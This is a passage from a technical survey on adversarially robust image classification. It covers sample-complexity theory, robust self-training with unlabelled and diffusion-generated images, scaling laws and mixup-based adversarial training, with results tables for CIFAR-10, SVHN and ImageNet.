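$$x = y\,\theta + \text{noise}, \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \approx c\,d^{1/4}$$

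Each value carries a signal of about 1, under noise with standard deviation σ. A single training example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ adversary with a fixed budget ε of up to 1/4, the number of examples n that suffices is of order

$$n \sim \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

No learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every method has a robust error of almost 50%, about the same as always choosing one class. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, but the constants in the theorem are unknown.

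Robust classification needs the extra examples because noise in the learned weights that is harmless on clean inputs helps the adversary. If a linear classifier's weights are the average of y·x over n training examples, each weight contains noise of about σ/√n. On a clean input, this noise largely cancels across the d coordinates, leaving a score of about d in favour of the right class. But an ℓ∞ adversary can reduce the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise doesn't cancel in that sum. The reduction is about εdσ/√n, so the classifier withstands the attack only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

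This result is about robust error. With enough examples there is no loss of clean accuracy in this model, because a classifier with 99% robust accuracy has at least 99% clean accuracy. The theorem doesn't quantify how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses with fewer examples.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 labelled training images. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under 20-step PGD. Their curves show the best result over several training budgets and network sizes, so they don't compare matched pairs of networks. Still, on all three datasets, a standard network usually had the best clean accuracy.

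The need for more data also depends on the kind of image. In a second model, every input value is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each value back to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1 and can learn to be robust from one example. Adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This is another reason not to expect MNIST results to carry over to photographs.

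### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that extra data can widen the gap in clean performance between adversarially trained and standard classifiers, depending on the perturbation budget ε. They study a linear classifier with bounded weights on Gaussian data, where each feature has mean signal μ and noise σ. Minimising their loss produces a standard classifier that gives each feature the largest allowed weight, with the sign of the feature's average correlation with the label in the training data. The robust classifier does the same if the size of that correlation exceeds ε, and otherwise ignores the feature.

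The table shows how often each classifier gives a feature with μ = 1 and σ = 2 its full weight with the correct sign. The percentages are calculated from the rule.

| Training examples | Standard (%) | Robust, ε = 0.9 (%) | Robust, ε = 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 52 | 40 |
| 25 | 99 | 60 | 11 |
| 100 | 100 | 69 | 1 |
| 400 | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 98 | 0 |

At ε = 0.9, the budget is smaller than the signal, which Chen and colleagues call the weak adversary regime. The standard classifier learns the feature faster than the robust classifier does, so the gap between them first grows and then disappears. At ε = 1.5, in the strong adversary regime, the robust classifier uses the feature only when a small sample exaggerates its correlation. More data corrects the exaggeration, the classifier stops using the feature, and the gap grows with every added example towards a positive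 limit.

Even against a weak adversary, the growing stage can be long. When all features have the same μ and σ, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap keeps growing at least as long as

$$n < \max\left\{\tfrac{3}{2},\; 2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\right\}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

If the noise is 100 times as large as the signal, this means up to 15,000 examples at ε = 0.5μ and about 46,000 at ε = 0.9μ (calculated). A dataset the size of CIFAR-10 could therefore be too small to show that the gap eventually closes.

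However, Chen and colleagues measure the gap with a linear loss, which depends on the size of the classifier's score as well as its sign. Halving all the weights would worsen this loss without changing any predictions, so the gap in loss can differ a lot from the gap in clean accuracy. They find similar regimes for data with two-valued features and in experiments with one-dimensional linear regression.

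*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) examines the robust model's performance on clean data rather than the gap between it and a standard model. More training data improves this performance when the adversary is weak and worsens it when the adversary is strong. With a medium adversary, the error follows a double descent, in which it falls, rises for a while as data are added, then falls again. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, the experiments behind these trends used only simulated data.

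Clarysse and colleagues tested a related effect on photographs. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 against an adversary that covers a 2 × 2 patch with a black square, which is a different kind of attack from ℓ∞ perturbations. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training when there were few images, and a lower one when there were many. In their linear simulations, the harm was greatest at intermediate sample sizes, because with very few examples standard training also failed to learn the signal. The gap between the two methods on CIFAR-10 seems to follow a similar pattern.

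In Chen and colleagues' model, the gap that remains with unlimited data comes only from features whose signal is no stronger than the budget. The finite-sample account assumes that such features don't matter in real images, while the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues depends on them. Both could be partly right about photographs. The gap would then narrow as the training set grows and level off above zero. Curves that end at 50,000 images can't rule this out. Matched pairs of networks trained on subsets of ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training images, would be a better test, provided the networks were large enough to fit the attacked images.

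## Unlabelled, generated and web-scale data

CIFAR-10 has no more labelled images to add, so researchers have extended its training set with web photographs and generated images that nobody labelled by hand. Both kinds raise clean and robust accuracy together, by more than the changes to the loss or the budget described so far. Whether they close the clean-accuracy gap depends on how much a standard network would gain from the same images.

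### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turn unlabelled images into training data in three steps, a procedure they call robust self-training:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images in the ordinary way, with no adversary.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image.
3. Adversarially train a new network on both sets, treating the pseudo-labels as correct.

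Their extra images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that includes CIFAR-10. Most images in that collection show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they first trained a WRN-28-10 to recognise those classes plus an eleventh, "none of these". They removed near-copies of the test images and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each class, 500,000 in all. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer show something else. Each training batch had 128 original and 128 extra images, so each original image appeared ten times as often as each extra one.

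The final network, another WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES, reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% under 40-step PGD with five restarts at 8/255. Their best TRADES network of the same architecture trained without the extra images reached 84.5% and 54.1%.

### Why a standard network assigns the labels

The labeller in step 2 is never attacked, so it can be as accurate as possible on clean images. Carmon and colleagues' labeller had 96.0% clean accuracy. A robust network with 84.5% clean accuracy would make almost four times as many errors (calculated), and the new network would learn those wrong labels.

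Carmon and colleagues support this with a comparison in which they adapted virtual adversarial training, which uses no pseudo-labels and only trains the network to give stable predictions on the extra images. With the same 500,000 images and the same architecture, this gave 83.2% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy. Robustness improved a little over training without the extra images, but clean accuracy did not. They suggest that a network in adversarial training never becomes accurate enough on clean images to learn from its own predictions.

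*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* explains the labeller's role using linear regression. In the example from the previous section, the true coefficients were (4, 0, 4), the standard fit was (0, 0, 4), and the added point required θ₁ + θ₂ = 4. The minimum-norm rule split the 4 equally. Robust self-training instead picks the fit whose predictions on unlabelled inputs differ least from those of the standard fit. With input variances λ₁ and λ₂, this means

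$$\min_{\theta_1+\theta_2=4}\; \lambda_1\theta_1^2 + \lambda_2\theta_2^2$$

For variances of 1 and 10, the solution is about (3.64, 0.36, 4). Its calculated expected squared error is 1.5, compared with 16 for the standard fit and 44 for the equal split. The second input varies a lot in the unlabelled data, so a large coefficient on it would change many predictions. With enough unlabelled data and no label noise, the clean error can't exceed the standard fit's. The true coefficients also satisfy the constraints, so moving the standard fit to the nearest point that satisfies them can't take it further from the true coefficients.

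The labels needn't be perfect for the new network to become robust. Carmon and colleagues prove this in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which θ is the true direction. If a share e of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the average of label times input over ñ unlabelled examples is roughly

$$(1-2e)\,\theta \;+\; \text{noise of size } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\tilde n}} \text{ per coordinate}$$

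When a third of the labels are wrong, the signal still points along θ but has a third of θ's length, and adding unlabelled examples reduces the noise. Almost all of the many examples that robustness requires in this model can therefore be unlabelled.

The same is partly true of images. When Carmon and colleagues kept only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels, robust self-training roughly matched the robust accuracy of the best earlier network trained with all 50,000. With few labels, the robust network's clean accuracy was only slightly higher than the labeller's. The labeller's errors thus seem to limit clean accuracy more than robustness, probably because a deep network can learn systematic labelling errors, whereas random errors would cancel out in the linear model.

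### How many extra images help

Gowal and colleagues repeated the comparison with plain PGD training and the same 500,000 images. The clean accuracy of their WRN-28-10 rose from 84.85% to 90.93%, and its robust accuracy under their usual combination of attacks rose from 50.80% to 58.41%. Both gains are far larger than the variation between their repeated runs. Other losses also benefit. With MART, for example, clean accuracy rose from 80.51% to 90.45% and robust accuracy from 51.93% to 58.25%.

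The network with extra images also trained for longer, but longer training alone doesn't explain the gain. Doubling the training time on the original images lowered clean accuracy to 83.11% and robust accuracy to 50.16%. The network still needed the longer training to benefit fully from the extra images. After a quarter of the time, the network with extra images had only 85.62% clean and 53.20% robust accuracy.

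Gowal and colleagues then collected their own sets from the same source. With 200,000 images, clean accuracy was 90.95% and robust accuracy 57.29%. With 500,000, the figures were 90.68% and 59.12%, and with a million, 91.00% and 58.89%. Nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy therefore comes from the first 200,000 images, and robust accuracy stops rising at 500,000. This is probably because the larger sets include lower-ranked images, which are less likely to show a CIFAR-10 class.

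Carmon and colleagues tested whether the relevance of the extra images matters by mixing in random Tiny Images. A set with about 80% relevant images worked nearly as well as the full selection, while a completely random set had no noticeable effect on adversarial training. The ratio of original to extra images also matters. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.95 points of robust accuracy by filling each batch with 30% original and 70% extra images instead of equal shares.

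### Generated images

An image generator can supply any number of suitable training images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal and colleagues used diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. Images from a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set improve adversarial training, even without outside photographs.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model with a lower Fréchet inception distance (FID), meaning that the statistics of its generated images were closer to those of real ones. Their best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 reached 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy, 4.58 points above the previous record, and also beat networks trained on additional real photographs.

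The table compares CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The figures for the 2021 and 2023 generators come from RobustBench. The first five rows use the attack combination of Gowal and colleagues (2020) and the others use AutoAttack. The results of the two tests differ by less than 0.1 points on the networks Gowal and colleagues checked with both.

| Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
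|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | None | 84.85 | 50.80 |
| WRN-28-10 | 200,000 from Tiny Images | 90.95 | 57.29 |
| WRN-28-10 | 500,000 from Tiny Images | 90.68 | 59.12 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million from Tiny Images | 91.00 | 58.89 |
| WRN-28-10, improved recipe | Tiny Images | 89.48 | 62.76 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million generated, squared-error loss | 88.10 | 61.51 |
| WRN-28-10 | 100 million generated, 2021 | 87.50 | 63.38 |
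| WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated, 2023 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 57.20 |
| WRN-70-16 | Tiny Images | 91.10 | 65.88 |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated, 2021 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated, 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Compared with the improved recipe on Tiny Images, a WRN-28-10 trained on 100 million of the older generated images had slightly higher robust accuracy but about two points lower clean accuracy. Training on 20 million images from the 2023 generator gave 4.94 points more clean accuracy and 3.93 points more robust accuracy than training on the older images (calculated). The training recipes also differ, but the comparison suggests that the quality of the images matters more than their number.

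On CIFAR-100, a WRN-70-16 reached 60.86% clean and 30.03% AutoAttack accuracy without extra images, 69.15% and 36.88% with Tiny Images, and 75.22% and 42.67% with 50 million generated images. Bunzel reports 80.75% clean accuracy for a standard WRN-28-10, which puts the calculated gaps at about 20, 11.6 and 5.5 points. That network is smaller and was trained without the extra images, so the gap to a matched standard network could be larger.

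Diffusion models may also help adversarial training through their internal features. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) aligns the classifier's internal features with a diffusion model's features, which it finds to be partially robust. It reports that this consistently improves adversarial training across settings and datasets, beyond what generated images achieve alone.

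### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the test loss L from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the FID. With their constants filled in, one of these formulas is

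$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The third doesn't shrink with either, so only better images can reduce it. A separate straight-line fit converts the loss into accuracy under 40-step PGD:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

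Their largest network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, was trained on 500 million samples, mostly generated images with an FID of about 1.65 to 1.8. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of roughly 74% (calculated). The trained network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

Further scaling improves robust accuracy slowly. Doubling both the network size and the number of images takes about four times the compute and adds only about 1.5 points (calculated). With generated images of the same quality, an infinitely large network and dataset would reach about 84% (calculated). With perfect images, the limit is about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current accelerators.

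The formulas also imply that, with high-quality images, the best use of additional compute is to grow the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate. By this standard, the earlier record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A WRN-82-8 with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 93.11% clean accuracy and 71.59% AutoAttack accuracy.

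The laws don't predict clean accuracy separately, because L is the TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean images with instability under attack. The 90% limit on robust accuracy implies only that clean accuracy would be at least 90%, which current networks already exceed. In trained networks, robust accuracy rose by 3.02 points from the 2023 WRN-70-16 to the WRN-94-16, while clean accuracy rose by only 0.43 (calculated). At that ratio, clean accuracy would reach about 96%, the level of a standard WRN-28-10, only as robust accuracy approached 90%. Two networks are weak evidence for this extrapolation, but most of the benefit of scaling now clearly goes to robustness.

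### What people see in the perturbed images

Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether the predicted limit came from the networks or from the test. Three members of their team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test images that the WRN-94-16 got wrong under AutoAttack. The three people correctly identified an average of about 64% of the attacked images (calculated), roughly 25 percentage points lower than for the clean versions. If people also recognised every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

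They call an attacked image invalid if it no longer clearly shows the labelled class. In practice, they counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

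This is evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change what an image shows, though Pang and colleagues assumed it couldn't. Like the bird and deer example from Balaji and colleagues, it doesn't contradict the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. Attacks used in training can have the same effect, and Bartoldson and colleagues found one that made a horse look partly like a dog. If this happens often, training on more images attacked in the same way won't recover the clean accuracy lost to labels that no longer fit the images.

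However, the number of invalid images is uncertain. The network misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack (calculated from its clean accuracy), and people misidentified about one in nine of the clean versions. Some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise at 32 × 32 pixels.

The close agreement between the human estimate and the predicted 90% limit may also be partly a coincidence. The human estimate depends on which network the attack targeted, and the perturbations were not designed to fool people.

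### Standard networks trained on the same images

Carmon and colleagues ran a rare direct test of whether the gap closes by giving standard training the same extra images. They tested CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WRN-28-10 and SVHN at 4/255 with a WRN-16-8. SVHN has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 extra ones whose known labels they could hide or use. The table gives robust accuracy under tuned PGD, with 40 steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 on SVHN, and calculated gaps.

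| Dataset and training images | Standard, clean (%) | Adversarial, clean (%) | Adversarial, robust (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labelled | 96.0 | 84.5 | 54.1 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, plus 500,000 pseudo-labelled | 96.4 | 89.7 | 62.5 | 6.7 |
| SVHN, 73,000 labelled | 96.6 | 94.7 | 75.3 | 1.9 |
| SVHN, plus 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 97.1 | 97.1 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| SVHN, plus 531,000 with true labels | 98.2 | 97.5 | 86.4 | 0.7 |

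On CIFAR-10, the extra images raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points after adversarial training and by only 0.4 after standard training. This shrank the clean-accuracy gap between the two methods by more than 40%, while robust accuracy rose. The gap also narrowed in relative terms. The adversarially trained network made 3.9 times as many clean errors as the standard one without the extra images and 2.9 times as many with them (calculated). The training lengths differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the change is too large for that to matter much. The result supports the finite-sample account for at least part of the gap.

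With pseudo-labels on SVHN, the clean-accuracy gap disappears at substantial robustness, but pseudo-labels hold back the standard network more than the adversarially trained one. A standard network can learn only so much from labels produced by another standard network of similar accuracy. Replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points for standard training and 0.4 for adversarial training, so a gap of 0.7 points reappeared. The CIFAR-10 gap of 6.7 points might also be larger if the extra images had true labels.

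Other improvements to standard training don't necessarily carry over to adversarial training. AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of strong image distortions during training, raises a standard WRN-28-10 to 97.4% clean accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images. Carmon and colleagues' adversarial training reached 84.5% clean and 47.4% robust accuracy with AutoAugment, compared with 84.8% and 47.5% without it. Measuring the clean-accuracy gap against a standard network trained with plain cropping and flipping can therefore understate the gap to a well-trained standard network.

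Neither Bartoldson and colleagues nor the RobustBench entries provide a standard network trained on the same generated images as the robust networks. The WRN-94-16's 93.68% is 2.3 points below the 96.00% that Bunzel lists for a standard WRN-28-10 and 3.7 points below the AutoAugment result (calculated), but both standard networks are much smaller and were trained only on the original images. Training a standard network for this comparison would take far less compute than adversarial training.

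### Web-scale training on ImageNet

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained the ViT-g that holds the ImageNet record of about 71% AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255. To limit the compute needed to train on a billion web images, it used small images and a weak attack for most of the training, then larger images and a stronger attack in the final phase.

The record shows that the gains in robustness extend well beyond CIFAR-10, but it doesn't establish how much of the clean-accuracy gap remains. It combines a very large network with far more data and a new training schedule. Measuring the gap would require the same ViT-g with standard training on the same images and schedule. CoCa, the best standard model in Bunzel's records, also learned from web-scale data, but it can't serve as the missing comparison because its architecture, data and training objective are different.

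## Mixing clean and adversarial inputs

Mixing clean inputs with adversarial ones makes fuller use of the original images and requires almost no extra computation. Some methods put both kinds of image in the same batch, and others blend two images into one.

### Half-clean batches

The simplest way to mix is to average the loss on each clean image with the loss on its attacked version:

$$L_{\text{half}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

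Tsipras and colleagues trained on a mix of clean and adversarial inputs to check whether adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy only because they never see a clean image in training. *Generalist* (2023), which proposes averaging the weights of a standard and a robust network, includes the same comparison for larger networks. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at the perturbation budget used in training, measured with PGD for the small ResNet and AutoAttack for the other two networks.

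| CIFAR-10 network and budget | Attacked images only (%) | Half clean, half attacked (%) | Change (points, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 86.54 / 57.79 | 88.27 / 55.60 | +1.73 / −2.19 |
| Small ResNet, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 79.57 / 41.93 | 84.72 / 37.56 | +5.15 / −4.37 |
| Small ResNet, ℓ2 1.25 | 75.75 / 39.76 | 81.74 / 34.45 | +5.99 / −5.31 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.32 / 44.37 | 87.84 / 40.06 | +3.52 / −4.31 |
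| WRN-32-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.32 / 46.11 | 89.27 / 44.81 | +1.95 / −1.30 |

Clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls in every row. With half-clean batches at 8/255, the small ResNet's clean accuracy is still 7.48 points below that of its standard counterpart (calculated), so most of the gap has another cause.

Lowering the TRADES weight β has much the same effect as training on half-clean batches. In *Generalist*, a ResNet-18 trained using TRADES with β = 1 has 87.88% clean and 40.32% AutoAttack accuracy, nearly the same as the half-and-half network. With the WRN-32-10, TRADES at β = 1 gives 2.07 points less clean accuracy but 5.00 points more robust accuracy than half-and-half training (calculated). Half-clean batches therefore trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy without improving the tradeoff between them.

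### Mixup

Mixup blends two training images and their labels, using the same random weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Suppose the first image is a cat with a red value of 100 at some pixel, the second is a truck with a value of 200 there, and λ is 0.7. The mixed image has a red value of 130 at that pixel, and its label is 70% cat and 30% truck. Training on these mixed images and labels encourages the network's predictions to change gradually between images, and mixing provides a nearly unlimited number of new inputs.

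In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) report that mixup raised the clean accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples from 95.57% to 96.75%. Accuracy under a one-step attack at 8/255 rose from 43.08% to 67.37%, but under 20-step PGD it was only 0.73%. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) explains the one-step result by proving that mixup training minimises an upper bound on an adversarial loss. Because mixup alone doesn't protect against iterative attacks, researchers have combined it with adversarial training.

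### Interpolated Adversarial Training

For each batch, Interpolated Adversarial Training (IAT) goes through four steps:

1. Mix pairs of clean images and compute the loss on the mixtures.
2. Attack each original image separately with seven-step PGD.
3. Mix pairs of attacked images, again with their labels, and compute the loss.
4. Average the two losses and update the weights.

One variant uses manifold mixup, which blends the network's internal features at a randomly chosen layer and sometimes the images themselves. Lamb and colleagues compared both versions with PGD training that also used half-clean batches, so the baseline also benefits from training on clean images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, converted from the paper's error rates.

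| Training | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 (%) | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 (%) | SVHN, WRN-28-10 (%) | SVHN, PreActResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.57 / 0.00 | 94.12 / 0.00 | 96.93 / 1.41 | 96.53 / 1.39 |
| Standard with mixup | 96.75 / 0.73 | 95.58 / 0.12 | 97.41 / 1.22 | 97.09 / 0.05 |
| PGD training, half clean | 87.68 / 45.13 | 85.88 / 39.00 | 93.86 / 46.53 | 94.73 / 45.60 |
| IAT, mixup | 93.55 / 45.11 | 89.88 / 38.38 | 96.53 / 41.60 | 96.37 / 45.38 |
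| IAT, manifold mixup | 93.52 / 44.82 | 89.70 / 38.20 | 96.62 / 47.21 | 96.39 / 45.87 |

For the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, IAT raises clean accuracy by 5.87 points with no measurable loss of robustness under this attack. This reduces the clean-accuracy gap to a standard network trained without mixup from 7.89 to 2.02 points. Against a standard network that also used mixup, IAT's gap is 3.20 points, less than half of the original 7.89 (all differences calculated).

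Lamb and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. Mixup effectively enlarges the training set, which should help if adversarial training needs more data. It may also stop the network from storing unnecessary detail. Features that carry less irrelevant detail are harder to match to arbitrary labels, so they tested the second explanation by freezing the features of trained networks and training a small second network on them to fit 10,000 random labels. The small network fitted 92.08% of the labels with features from standard training, 97.00% with those from PGD training and 71.00% with those from IAT using manifold mixup.

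They also prove that the loss on attacked mixtures is approximately an upper bound on the ordinary adversarial loss, with a small additional perturbation. The approximation is good when the larger mixing weight is close to one. In their mixup experiments, the relevant weight averages only about two thirds (calculated from the distribution they use), so the proof doesn't guarantee that the trained networks are robust.

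Other measurements in the IAT paper suggest that the method is more fragile than the main results imply. On SVHN with the WRN-28-10, increasing the attack from 7 to 20 PGD steps lowered the accuracy of mixup-based IAT by 12.66 points, compared with 6.50 for the baseline (calculated). On CIFAR-10 with the PreActResNet-18, it was more accurate than the baseline against attacks with a budget of 1/255 (82.10% against 78.56%) but less accurate at 10/255 (21.51% against 25.34%). Training at a smaller budget would probably produce the same pattern.

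### Interpolated Adversarial Training under AutoAttack

Later tests with AutoAttack are much less favourable to IAT. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) reports 86.45% clean and 41.27% AutoAttack accuracy for an IAT-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.15% and 44.71% for plain PGD training. IAT therefore shows the usual tradeoff, gaining 2.30 points of clean accuracy and losing 3.44 points of AutoAttack accuracy.

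The results in *Generalist* are worse.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | 20-step PGD at 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 84.32 | 48.29 | 44.37 |
| | Half clean, half attacked | 87.84 | 44.51 | 40.06 |
| | IAT | 84.60 | 40.83 | 35.13 |
| WRN-32-10 | PGD | 87.32 | 49.01 | 46.11 |
| | Half clean, half attacked | 89.27 | 48.95 | 44.81 |
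| | IAT | 87.93 | 50.55 | 43.80 |

With the WRN-32-10, IAT has higher accuracy than PGD training under 20-step PGD but lower accuracy under AutoAttack. Half-and-half training has higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy than IAT with either network, so adding mixup reduced both here. *Generalist++*, an October 2025 extension, reports similar figures for IAT: 83.70% clean and 35.13% AutoAttack accuracy with the ResNet-18, and 88.04% and 42.23% with the WRN-32-10.

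These evaluations don't show how robust Lamb and colleagues' own networks were. None of the later IAT networks comes close to the 93.55% clean accuracy of their WRN-28-10, so the implementations or training schedules must differ considerably. AutoAttack would probably also lower the original 45.11% robust accuracy, by an unknown amount. For now, the evidence doesn't support the claim that IAT keeps the robustness of ordinary adversarial training while recovering most of the lost accuracy.

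### Mixing before or after the attack

Part of the problem may be that IAT perturbs the images separately before mixing them, so the perturbations can partly cancel. In the cat and truck example, suppose the attack raises the cat's red value from 100 to 108 and lowers the truck's from 200 to 192. With λ = 0.7, the mixture's red value is 133.2, only 3.2 above that of the clean mixture. An attack on the mixture itself could have raised the value by the full 8 levels, to 138.

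*Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) compared both orders using a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255. Unlike IAT, all the versions it compared trained only on attacked images. In the paper's own method, the adversary perturbs both source images and adjusts the mixing weight to make the prediction on the mixture as wrong as possible. The CIFAR-10 test uses a setting of AutoAttack that needs less compute than the full version and gave nearly the same result on the one network tested with both.

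| Training | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, 100-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only, no mixup | 83.3 | 47.3 | 56.7 | 24.9 |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5 | 47.1 | 50.3 | 28.5 |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5 | 46.6 | 55.7 | 27.2 |
| Joint optimisation | 79.8 | 48.7 | 52.0 | 29.1 |

Every form of mixup lowers clean accuracy, and attacking the mixture lowers it the most, as expected from a stronger adversary. On CIFAR-10, attacking the mixture raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 49.8% to 51.9% but didn't improve accuracy under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 gains may also be overstated, since Bunk and colleagues tested them only with PGD.

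The joint method improves robustness slightly but loses several points of clean accuracy. With a much larger WRN-34 on CIFAR-10, it gains 0.70 points of accuracy under full AutoAttack and loses 1.16 points on clean images (calculated).

Bunk and colleagues attribute the improvement to a larger search space, but only the adjustable mixing weight enlarges it. With a fixed weight, their adversary can reach the same mixtures as one that mixes the inputs before perturbing them, because a weighted average of two perturbations within the budget is also within the budget. On CIFAR-100, fixing the weight gave 53.8% clean and 29.2% PGD accuracy, slightly better on both measures than adjusting it.

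Mixing attacked images therefore doesn't explain the high clean accuracy that Lamb and colleagues reported. Applying mixup to the clean half of the loss may explain it instead. Training a network with mixup on that half alone would test this.

The order of mixing and attacking also made little difference in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, whose attack perturbs both the image and its encoding in an image generator. On CIFAR-10, mixing after the attack gave 83.08% clean and 47.59% AutoAttack accuracy, and mixing before it gave 83.16% and 47.58%. The paper nevertheless argues that mixing afterwards harms robustness. Its mixing weights are usually very close to 0 or 1, so most of its mixtures are almost entirely one image and any effect of the order would be small.

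Wang and colleagues' 2026 consistency loss interpolates between attacked versions of a single image instead of mixing images of different classes.

### Mixup and CutMix as augmentation

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) had already found that mixup helps little in adversarial training. They tested the mix-then-attack version in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, and according to Bunk and colleagues, it did worse than well-tuned PGD training alone. Early stopping was a simpler protection against overfitting, and mixup offered little beyond it.

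Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) reached a more positive conclusion about CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by area. If a patch of a truck covers 30% of a cat picture, the label is 70% cat and 30% truck. Unlike mixup, CutMix takes each pixel unchanged from one of the two images.

CutMix improved robust accuracy when training also averaged the network's weights over time, probably because augmentation delays overfitting, so the average includes more good checkpoints. But higher robust accuracy doesn't by itself narrow the clean-accuracy gap. Standard networks can also be trained with CutMix, so a fair comparison would use it for both the standard and the robust network.

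### Adversarial Vertex Mixup

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, interpolate between a clean image and a point beyond its own attacked version. Their method, AVmixup, first computes an ordinary perturbation δ, then extends it by a factor γ to a point they call the adversarial vertex. Training uses a random point on the line between the clean image and the vertex:

$$x_{\text{av}} = x + \gamma\delta, \qquad \hat{x} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)x_{\text{av}}, \qquad \alpha \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

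AVmixup uses γ = 2 on CIFAR-10, which makes the vertex the same point as the helper image in HAT, but AVmixup uses this point to make the label less certain as the perturbation grows. The clean image keeps its full label, and the vertex's label gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%.

Suppose the attack raises a red value in a cat picture from 100 to 108. The value at the vertex is 116. At α = 0.75, the training image has a value of 104 and is labelled 77.5% cat. At α = 0.5, the value is 108 and the label is 55% cat, with 5% for each other class. About half of the training images lie beyond the usual budget, but their labels give the correct class a probability below 55%.

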